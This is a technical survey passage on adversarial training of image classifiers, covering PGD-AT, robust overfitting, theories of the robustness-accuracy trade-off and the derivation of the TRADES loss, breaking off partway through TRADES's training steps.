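# Adversarial Training with Auxiliary Examples and Targets

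## Adversarial training and what an auxiliary example or target adds to it

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. Neural networks do this very well on ordinary pictures but very badly on pictures that someone has altered to fool them, even when the change is too small for a person to notice. The standard defense is adversarial training, which generates such altered pictures during training and teaches the network to give them their original labels. This makes the network harder to fool but usually somewhat less accurate on unaltered pictures. Many later methods add another kind of input, a different target or another loss term to adversarial training, aiming for a better trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

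*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for an input $x$ that the classifier correctly assigns to class $y$. It is a second input $x'$ that the classifier assigns to a different class and whose distance from $x$ is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. The usual distance is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255. Each of the 3,072 numbers in a photograph can then change by up to 8 units on the 0-to-255 scale, about 3% of the range, and all of them can change at once.

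Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when a named attack perturbs them within the budget. The choice of attack matters because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound.

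### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for network weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small over the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

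The inner maximisation is the attack: find the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that hurts the current network most. The outer minimisation is the training: choose weights for which even that worst case has a low loss. If the inner maximum really were small for every input, no permitted perturbation could fool the network. In practice nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training on the results with cross-entropy and the original labels is what the literature calls PGD-AT. One step of it, on one batch of images, goes like this:

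1. Shift every pixel value of each image by a random amount within the budget. This is the starting point $x^0$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, holding the weights fixed. Keep only its sign, and move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project: pull back any pixel value that has left the permitted interval around the original image, or the valid range of pixel values.
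4. Repeat the second and third operations a set number of times. In symbols, $x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$, where $\Pi$ is the projection.
5. Feed the final perturbed images to the network with their original labels, and update the weights by ordinary gradient descent on that loss.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of size 2 and limited the total change to each pixel value to 8, both on the 0-to-255 scale. Seven steps of 2 add up to 14, so a pixel value that keeps moving in one direction will reach the limit from most starting points, and the projection then holds it there. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so each weight update takes eight such pairs of passes, compared with one in ordinary training. A method that also attacks a second version of each image needs even more.

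The fifth operation treats the perturbed image as a fixed data point, even though the perturbation depends on the weights. The justification is Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, which states that for a continuously differentiable loss, the gradient at a maximiser of the inner problem gives a descent direction for the whole min-max objective. Deep networks violate the conditions (their activation functions have kinks, and PGD finds only approximate maxima), so the case for the method is partly empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around single images, and the runs ended at many different points with very similar loss values, which suggests that using one run per image loses little.

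A single large gradient step takes less compute than PGD, but when they trained on examples from it at the larger perturbation budgets, the network overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD. When they trained on PGD examples instead, their wide residual network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reaches 95.2% clean accuracy when trained only on unperturbed images.

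The loss $L$ here is the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when $p_y$ is 0.9 and about 2.3 when $p_y$ is 0.1. This literature also repeatedly uses the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which measures how far a distribution $q$ is from a distribution $p$ and is zero when the two are equal. It is not symmetric, so the order of the arguments matters.

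An ordinary label is a "one-hot" distribution, with all its probability on the correct class, and the KL divergence from that label to the network's prediction equals the cross-entropy. PGD-AT therefore already pulls the prediction on a perturbed image towards a target distribution, and the same loss works with a softer target that gives some probability to other classes.

### Reading a robust accuracy

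Most of the trustworthy robustness numbers come from two kinds of test. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks, both gradient-based and gradient-free, and counts an input as robust only if all four fail. The other kind is the adaptive attack, which researchers design against a particular defence after studying how it works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences this way, and on that basis they argue in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that no automatic procedure can replace adaptive attacks. AutoAttack is a common benchmark, but Croce and Hein themselves call it a minimal test.

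*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained a ResNet-18, a small and very common image network, with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget. Averaged over three runs, clean accuracy was 82.92%, and robust accuracy was 51.81% under 10-step PGD, 50.34% under 100-step PGD and 46.74% under AutoAttack. Because the choice of attack alone changed the robust accuracy of the same networks by about five points, a PGD result in one paper is not directly comparable with an AutoAttack result in another.

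Changing the architecture changes the figure by a similar amount. With the same training recipe, the much larger WideResNet-28-10 reached 87.49% clean accuracy and 50.96% under AutoAttack. The choice of training method has less effect than one might expect. Wang and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 with four established methods, including PGD-AT, and all four scored between 46.70% and 47.72% under AutoAttack. They estimate that robustness among methods that use no extra data has improved by about one percentage point a year since 2018. A claimed five-point gain from a new loss term is therefore reason to check the attack, the network and the baseline first.

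### Robust overfitting

The PGD-AT baseline is easy to understate because its robust accuracy on test data can fall as training continues. In ordinary deep learning, by contrast, test accuracy generally holds or improves with longer training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test set under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training set kept rising.

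This is robust overfitting. Clean accuracy does not reveal it, since in the same run it rose from 86.1% at the best checkpoint to 86.6% at the end. Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on three other data sets. The effect was strongest on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where further training of a published robust model reduced its robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5% at a budget of 4/255. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not remove the effect. Wider networks performed better throughout but still got worse late in training.

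The simple cure is early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint that was most robust. The published advantage of TRADES over PGD-AT came largely from comparing an early checkpoint of TRADES with a late checkpoint of PGD-AT. TRADES, which adds to the clean loss a penalty for predictions that change under attack, had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, and many regarded this as a clear algorithmic advance. Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD-AT early and got 57.7% with the same architecture and attack. When they trained TRADES to the end, it overfitted too, and its robust accuracy fell from a peak of 55.0% to 49.4% under their own, slightly stronger attack.

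The two methods also perform about equally under AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD. When Croce and Hein used it to test released models, the early-stopped PGD-AT model had 53.42% robust accuracy and the TRADES model had 53.08%. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since each model had been trained by its own developers, and a difference of a third of a point isn't meaningful. But the results make it hard to argue that weaker attacks had hidden a large lead for TRADES.

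There is a fair objection to these figures: choosing the best checkpoint by its score on the test set is a mild form of cheating. Rice and colleagues checked how much it matters by holding out 1,000 training images and stopping on those. On a ResNet-18 the honest procedure gave 53.1% robust accuracy, against 53.3% for the checkpoint that the test set would have picked. They then tried the usual remedies for overfitting on the same network and trained each to the end:

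| Remedy, with PGD-AT on a ResNet-18 | Robust accuracy under 10-step PGD |
|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.1% |
| Cutout (masking a patch of each image) | 51.2% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 50.9% |
| $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights | 47.0% |
| $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights | 44.8% |

None of them beat early stopping. Only adding more data clearly improved on early stopping alone. With 500,000 extra images labelled by a standard classifier, the best checkpoint reached 59.8%. The score still varied widely between epochs late in training, and without early stopping, the average with the extra data was no better than early stopping alone.

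An auxiliary example or target can easily help only by reducing overfitting, since almost any extra constraint slows memorisation of the training set. If a paper compares final checkpoints, such a method will beat PGD-AT by several points, but this shows only that it overfits less. In the first experiment of Rice and colleagues, the choice of checkpoint changed the result by eight points. Wang and colleagues selected the best checkpoint for each of the four methods they compared, and about one point separated them. The networks and attacks differ, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable, but the gap is wide enough that a comparison is of little use if it doesn't state which checkpoint was used.

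### Where something can be added

A slightly more general way of writing the training loss shows what there is to change:

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_j\; w_j\,\ell_j\big(f(x_j),\,t_j\big)$$

For each labelled image in the data set $D$, the network $f$ receives one or more inputs $x_j$. Each input has a target $t_j$, a loss function $\ell_j$ that compares the prediction with the target, and a weight $w_j$. PGD-AT is the simplest case. Its only term has the PGD example as input, the one-hot label as target, cross-entropy as the loss and a weight of 1. It has no term for the clean image.

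The most direct addition to adversarial training is another input $x_j$. Here, an auxiliary example is any input beyond the clean one and its ordinary adversarial version. HAT, for example, moves the image twice as far in the direction of the adversarial perturbation and trains on the result as a third version of the image, a "helper" with a different label.

Changing $t_j$ gives an auxiliary target, which is any training signal other than the original one-hot label. In knowledge distillation, for example, a second network, called the teacher, outputs probabilities for the image, perhaps 80% cat and 15% dog, and the network in training is trained to match those instead of the label "cat".

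The next components are the loss terms $\ell_j$ and their weights $w_j$. The TRADES penalty is an extra $\ell_j$. GAIRAT, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues describe, keeps the same loss terms but changes $w_j$, giving more weight to images close to the boundary between two classes.

The output of $f$ can have more entries than there are real classes. Wang and colleagues double the number, so that a ten-class problem gets twenty outputs. Perturbed images can then be assigned to the ten added "dummy" classes, each of which is mapped back to its real class. Finally, $D$ itself can be enlarged, for instance with unlabelled photographs from the web that are given labels by an ordinary classifier.

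These places overlap, and one method often makes changes in several. HAT changes an input and its target together. The TRADES penalty is a loss term that compares the network's prediction on the perturbed image with its prediction on the clean one, so the clean prediction is in effect an auxiliary target.

Other popular changes alter none of the symbols above. One method that Wang and colleagues list perturbs the network's weights during training as well as its inputs. Another combines distillation with averaging the weights over training. Comparing the second method with plain PGD-AT cannot separate the effect of the teacher's targets from that of the averaging, which requires a PGD-AT baseline with averaged weights.

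## Why robustness tends to cost clean accuracy

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide residual network on CIFAR-10 by about eight points, which is close to the average for published robust networks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinarily trained ones. Among pairs with exactly the same architecture, the robust networks' clean accuracy was on average 7.9 points lower on CIFAR-10, 14.0 points lower on CIFAR-100 (a similar set of photographs with a hundred classes) and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. One robust ImageNet network scored 0.4 points above its ordinarily trained counterpart, but Bunzel took the ordinary figures from the original training recipes, and later recipes do better.

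Researchers disagree about whether any classifier could be robust without losing clean accuracy. If the most accurate classifier on clean images is necessarily fragile, a new loss term or target can only trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy. If a classifier that does well on both exists but training fails to find it, an auxiliary example or target might help.

### Classes that conflict under attack

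Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a two-class problem in which no classifier can have both very high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}, \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

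With $p = 0.95$, the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. A single weak feature is almost useless, because its mean is only $\eta$ away from zero and its noise has a standard deviation of 1. But averaging $d$ weak features reduces that standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{d}$. If $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$, the sign of the average is right more than 99% of the time, so a classifier that ignores the strong feature does better than one that relies on it. For $d = 3{,}072$, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, $\eta$ is about 0.054.

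Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or about 0.11. This is far too little to flip the strong feature, but it is enough to move the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The average then has the wrong sign more than 99% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$ against this attacker. The attack gives an input from class $+1$ weak features with exactly the distribution of class $-1$, while its strong feature usually still has the value $+1$. The attacked input therefore looks like a natural input from class $-1$ whose strong feature is wrong. Such natural inputs make up 5% of class $-1$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must label most of them $-1$, and it will also label most of the matching attacked inputs $-1$.

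When $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. Tsipras and colleagues show that adversarial training of a linear support vector machine leads to this solution, while ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) similarly proves that, on structured data, ordinary training gives neural networks good clean accuracy but poor robust accuracy, while adversarial training makes them learn the robust features.

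Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced TRADES, give an even simpler example. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, the budget is 0.1, and the label alternates every 0.1: negative from 0 to 0.1, positive from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on. The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest clean error that the distribution allows, follows this pattern exactly. The natural error (the error on clean inputs) and the robust error then come out as follows:

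| Classifier | Natural error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0 | 1 |
| Always positive | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Bayes classifier fails under attack at every point, because each point is within 0.1 of a stretch with the opposite label. The constant classifier is wrong on half of the inputs, but no perturbation can change its answer, so its accuracy under attack stays at 1/2. No other classifier can do better. Each point $x$ in a negative stretch pairs with the positive point $x + 0.1$. An attacker can move either point to the midpoint $x + 0.05$, where the classifier's label is wrong for one of them.

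This example depends on a budget as wide as the stretches. With stretches 0.1 wide and a budget of only 0.01, an attack works only within 0.01 of one of the nine label changes, so the Bayes classifier has a robust error of 0.18, much better than that of the constant classifier. Whether the example applies to photographs therefore depends on how far apart their classes are compared with the budget.

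### Do real images conflict in this way?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured that distance on four image sets. On CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The budget is 0.031, so an attacker cannot make the two images identical, even by perturbing both. The smallest distance across the four sets was 0.094, on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, after Yang and colleagues set aside three duplicate or very noisy images. This is still more than twice the budget.

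Yang and colleagues then prove that this separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. If every two classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can assign each input to the class with the nearest member. A perturbation of size $r$ leaves an input within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from every other class, so the classifier is right on every clean input and, apart from exact ties, on every attacked one. The construction of Tsipras and colleagues has no such gap, because Gaussian noise has no upper limit and the two classes overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification comes from current training methods and isn't intrinsic to the task.

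Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured finite samples and that unseen images from the same distribution could lie closer together. A larger problem is that a sample from the construction of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With 3,072 independent weak features, two inputs almost always differ a lot in at least one of them. Among 50,000 such inputs, the closest pair from different classes would still differ by more than 3 in some feature, far more than the attack size of 0.11. The measurements therefore rule out the interval example as a description of these images, but not a conflict between strong and weak features.

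Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that people barely notice adversarial perturbations, so human vision is an accurate and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had already addressed this argument, noting that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. A network that stops using those features may lose accuracy, even if a perfect robust classifier exists.

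It may also be impossible to learn the robust classifier from the available examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems in which a classifier with 100% robust accuracy always exists and a simple algorithm always finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem shows that these two facts don't guarantee that a robust classifier can be learned.

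Trained networks are very different from the nearest-class rule in the proof by Yang and colleagues. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network assigned the image to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. By the same measure, real photographs of one class vary in about ten. A region that extends in almost every dimension of image space passes close to every photograph, so a small perturbation can reach it. Across 18 networks, a lower dimension for these generated images correlated with higher robust accuracy, though this is more directly relevant to why networks are fragile than to why robustness lowers clean accuracy.

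Two theoretical results from 2026 help show how large a conflict in the data could be. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) considers two-class problems in which the classifier can take any shape. For a fixed distribution, the best robust classifier's boundary lies at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ from the Bayes boundary, or a constant times $\epsilon$ if the Bayes boundary is smooth. This is consistent with the interval example, where the stretches narrow as the budget shrinks.

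Morris and colleagues present their result as the complement of Nakkiran's earlier argument that robustness conflicts with simplicity and that clean accuracy falls because the available classifiers aren't complex enough. But Morris and colleagues bound the distance between boundaries, which isn't the same as lost accuracy, and their constants depend on the distribution. Their finite-data version also requires a sample count that grows like $\epsilon^{-Cd}$, with $C$ between 3/2 and 3. With $C = 2$ and the dimension and budget of CIFAR-10, that count has more than 9,000 digits, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a real image set.

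*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that when classes follow overlapping Gaussian distributions, adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even with unlimited data. Under its assumptions, the best direction for separating attacked inputs differs from the best direction for clean ones, so adversarial training strictly increases the clean error. This is compatible with the result of Morris and colleagues, who bound how far the boundary moves but don't claim that it stays fixed.

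### Too few training examples

Robust classification can need much more data than ordinary classification, even when the two don't conflict. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for two Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Inputs of class $y = \pm 1$ have mean $y\theta^*$, where $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt{d}$. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation $\sigma$ of order $d^{1/4}$, so it is much larger than the signal in that coordinate, but the signal adds up over many coordinates.

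A single labelled example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%. The classifier uses the example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. Averaging about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples is enough for a robust error of at most 1% at a constant budget. Schmidt and colleagues also show that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, the expected robust error of any algorithm is close to 1/2, which a constant classifier also achieves.

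The $\sqrt{d}$ comes from the noise left in the weights. An attack on a linear classifier can lower the score of the correct class by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. When the weights are an average of $n$ examples, each weight contains noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and this noise alone lets the attack lower the score by roughly $\epsilon d \sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The true signal contributes about $d$ to the score, so the attack stays weaker than the signal only if $n$ is larger than about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is of order $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. On clean inputs, the errors from this noise mostly cancel, but an attacker can make them all lower the correct class's score.

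Whether robustness requires more data depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$. Linear classifiers again need many more examples under attack, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to $\pm 1$ removes the perturbation and needs no more examples than it would without an attack. They suggest this is one reason robustness is comparatively easy to achieve on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are almost entirely black and white.

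Strictly, the theorem explains low robust accuracy but not why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues address that question by showing that extra training points can increase clean error even when their labels are correct. They use linear regression without noise, where the target is $y = x^\top\theta^*$ and training picks the smallest weight vector that fits the data exactly.

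In their three-dimensional example, the true weights are $(1, 0, 1)$ and the training set is the single point $(0, 0, 1)$, whose target is 1. The smallest weights that fit this point are $(0, 0, 1)$, so only the first weight is wrong. Adding the point $(1, 1, 0)$ with its correct target, 1, changes the smallest fitting weights to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 1)$. The first weight has improved, but the second, which was right, is now off by $\tfrac12$.

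Whether this matters depends on the distribution of new inputs. Suppose the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have mean zero, with variances 1 and 9. The mean squared error on new inputs rises from 1 to $\tfrac14(1 + 9) = 2.5$. With these true weights, adding the new point increases this error whenever the second variance is more than three times the first.

Raghunathan and colleagues give another example where, unlike in this one, the added points are small perturbations of the original points. The true function is a staircase, and a handful of training points lie roughly on a straight line through it. A smooth curve fitted to those points is nearly that line and predicts well everywhere. When the training set also includes slightly shifted copies of each point, labeled with the correct height of their step, the curve has to be flat near each original point. Its predictions then become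 very inaccurate in regions with few points.

In both cases the data doesn't determine all of the model's weights, and the extra points push the undetermined weights in a harmful direction. The harm disappears when there are enough examples to determine every weight, or when the inputs vary equally in all directions. Consistent with this, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced clean accuracy less as they added labelled images. Their theory also supports robust self-training, which uses extra images labelled by an ordinary network.

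Tsipras and colleagues found the opposite trend. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues mention concurrent theory by Min and colleagues in which, for small perturbations, the drop in clean accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks. This could reconcile the two findings if the two groups saw different parts of the same curve, but that is a guess, since both ran experiments on CIFAR-10.

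The kind of extra data may matter too. In the simple model from *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), adding hard training examples raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them when the perturbation budget exceeds the signal that separates the classes.

On real images, the strongest sign of a data shortage is the gap between training and test accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yang and colleagues, a network trained with PGD-AT correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and about 93% of them under a 10-step PGD attack. On test images, it scored 83.5% and 43.5%. The network was large enough to be both accurate and robust on the images it had seen. The data could still contain a conflict between accuracy and robustness, since a network can memorise images without finding a rule that works on new ones.

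If the shortage of data is the problem, ordinary remedies for overfitting should help. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. With TRADES at its heaviest penalty, robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3% and clean accuracy stayed about the same. With PGD-AT, clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.4. These networks had fitted their training images almost completely, so early stopping might have produced some of the same gain.

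### The decision boundary, and what each explanation predicts

Another explanation is that adversarial training puts the decision boundary in the wrong place. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) describes a widely held view that adversarial training produces a more complicated boundary than ordinary training does, so the network generalises worse. A related claim, which motivated HAT, is that adversarial training creates an excessive margin between the boundary and some images.

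The explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions about what should reduce the clean-accuracy cost at a fixed budget:

| Source of the cost | More data | Larger network | New loss, inputs or targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes conflict under attack | Some cost remains | Some cost remains | One accuracy rises at the expense of the other |
| Network is too simple | Cost remains | Cost falls | Little change |
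| Too few examples | Cost eventually falls | No gain by itself | Both accuracies can rise if the change reduces overfitting |
| Boundary is badly placed | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | Both accuracies can rise if the change moves the boundary |

Network size seems to explain only a small part of the drop in clean accuracy. In the figures Bunzel collected, an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches 93.0% clean accuracy and an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0%. Wang and colleagues' PGD-AT versions were about 10 points lower for the small network and 8.5 for the large one, though some of that difference could come from the training recipes.

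The last column matters most for auxiliary examples and targets. We learn little from a method that raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy, because that result is consistent with every explanation. If a method raises both with the same data and network, the PGD-AT baseline had not reached any limit set by the data. We would still need to compare the method with an early-stopped baseline to know whether the gains came from a better decision boundary or from less overfitting.

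## TRADES: the clean prediction as the target for the perturbed input

The single loss term of PGD-AT is high both when the network gets the clean image wrong and when it gets the clean image right but changes its answer under attack. TRADES uses separate terms for these failures, with cross-entropy on the clean image for the first, the penalty for differences between the perturbed and clean predictions for the second, and a weight to balance them. Zhang and colleagues derived this loss from an upper bound on the robust error.

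### Splitting the robust error

The derivation covers two classes, with labels $y = \pm 1$. A function $f$ gives each input $x$ a score $f(x)$, and the classifier predicts the sign of the score, so it is correct whenever $f(x)y > 0$.

An input counts towards the robust error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}$ if the classifier gives a wrong answer anywhere within distance $\epsilon$ of it. This can happen because the classifier is wrong on the clean input itself, which is the natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$. It can also happen because the classifier is right on the clean input but the decision boundary, where $f = 0$, passes within $\epsilon$. Zhang and colleagues call the probability of this the boundary error, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$. No input belongs to both groups, so the errors add up exactly:

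$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The PGD-AT network of Mądry and colleagues has a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of at least 41.5%. Most of its failures under attack are on images that it classifies correctly without the perturbation.

Both errors count mistakes, and gradient descent can't minimize a count directly because almost every small change to the weights leaves it unchanged. Training therefore needs a smoother surrogate loss $\phi(\alpha)$, where $\alpha = f(x)y$ is the margin, that is large when the margin is negative. Common choices are the hinge loss $\max(1 - \alpha, 0)$ and the logistic loss $\log_2(1 + e^{-\alpha})$.

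For the natural error, Zhang and colleagues use an older theorem by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe. It requires a "classification-calibrated" surrogate, which means that scoring an input on the side of its less likely label always costs more than the best available score. Let $\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)$ be the average surrogate loss, and let a star mark the lowest value that any function can reach. Then there is a function $\psi$, which depends only on $\phi$, such that

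$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}^* \le \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}_\phi^*\big)$$

For the hinge loss, $\psi(\theta) = \theta$, so an excess surrogate loss of 0.02 implies an excess error of at most 0.02. For the exponential loss, $\psi(\theta) = 1 - \sqrt{1-\theta^2}$, so the same excess surrogate loss implies only that the excess error is below 0.2.

The boundary error takes three steps:

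1. Drop the condition that the classifier is right on the clean input. What remains is the probability that an input lies within $\epsilon$ of the boundary, which is at least as large.
2. Rewrite closeness to the boundary as a disagreement. An input is within $\epsilon$ of the boundary when some $x'$ in its neighbourhood has a score of the opposite sign, so that $f(x)f(x') < 0$.
3. Replace the count of such disagreements with the surrogate $\phi(f(x)f(x')/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is any positive number. If $\phi(0) \ge 1$, as it is for the usual losses, the surrogate is at least 1 wherever the signs differ, and it is never negative.

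The label disappears in step 1. From there on, the argument concerns only whether the classifier changes its answer, and the penalty in the final loss inherits this. Putting the pieces together gives theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}^* \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}_\phi^*\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big)$$

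It holds for every data distribution, every measurable $f$ and every $\lambda > 0$.

### How tight the bound is, and what it leaves open

By theorem 3.2, the bound is tight. For any value $\theta$ between 0 and 1 on the left-hand side and any small tolerance, there are a distribution, an $f$ and a $\lambda$ for which the excess surrogate loss is within that tolerance of the smallest value theorem 3.1 permits. So no better bound of this form can hold for all distributions. The bound can still be loose on a particular set of photographs, because theorem 3.2 concerns only the worst case.

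The proof also shows less than the word "tight" suggests. Zhang and colleagues place all the probability on two points and choose a function that is negative everywhere. This function has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero and all of its robust error is natural error. A small enough $\lambda$ makes the penalty almost zero too. The proof therefore doesn't show how closely the penalty follows the boundary error when that error is above zero.

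Zhang and colleagues also checked the bound numerically by training a small network to tell the digit 1 from the digit 3 in MNIST, with the hinge loss and a budget of 0.1. For four values of $\lambda$, the two sides of the bound differed by 0.0059 to 0.0068, which they describe as very small. But the robust error was only 0.0057 to 0.0066, so even on this very easy task the bound was about twice the quantity it bounds.

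Training a deep network with TRADES departs from the theorem in several ways. Zhang and colleagues drop $\psi^{-1}$ to keep the implementation simple and rely on $\lambda$ to compensate. They analyse the whole population of inputs and leave finite training sets to future work, so the theorem doesn't rule out the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues later found in TRADES. The bound contains an exact maximum, but PGD may find only a high value, so a loss computed from PGD examples can fall below the true bound. They also describe the extension from two classes to many as a heuristic.

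Later theory gives a more general reason for caution. A surrogate loss is consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the error. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) proves that no convex margin loss is consistent for the robust error, which rules out most of the usual surrogates. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) points out that earlier work had wrongly inferred consistency under attack from calibration. The upper bound in theorem 3.1 still holds, but it helps only as far as training can lower it, and the network with the lowest bound may not have the lowest robust error.

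### The loss and the algorithm in practice

For more than two classes, let $p(x)$ be the vector of probabilities that the network gives to the classes. The form of TRADES in common use is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

where $\beta$ stands for $1/\lambda$. Most users set it to 6 on CIFAR-10. *SORA* (2026), a paper on cheaper adversarial training, still does so for its TRADES baseline.

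Zhang and colleagues write the penalty as a general multi-class loss between the two predictions, with cross-entropy as their example. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction. The entropy doesn't depend on $x'$, so both forms lead to the same attack, but the cross-entropy form would also reward confident clean predictions during the weight update. Zhang and colleagues remark that one can exchange the loss's two arguments, and *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2022) prints TRADES with the perturbed prediction first.

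One training step on a batch of images goes as follows:

1. Compute the clean prediction $p(x)$ for each image.
2. Start the attack at $x' = x + 0.001\,z$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. The noise is necessary because the penalty is at its minimum when $x' = x$, so its gradient there is zero and the attack could not begin.
3. Run $K$ steps of PGD on $x'$, raising the divergence between $p(x)$ and $p(x')$ instead of the labelled loss.
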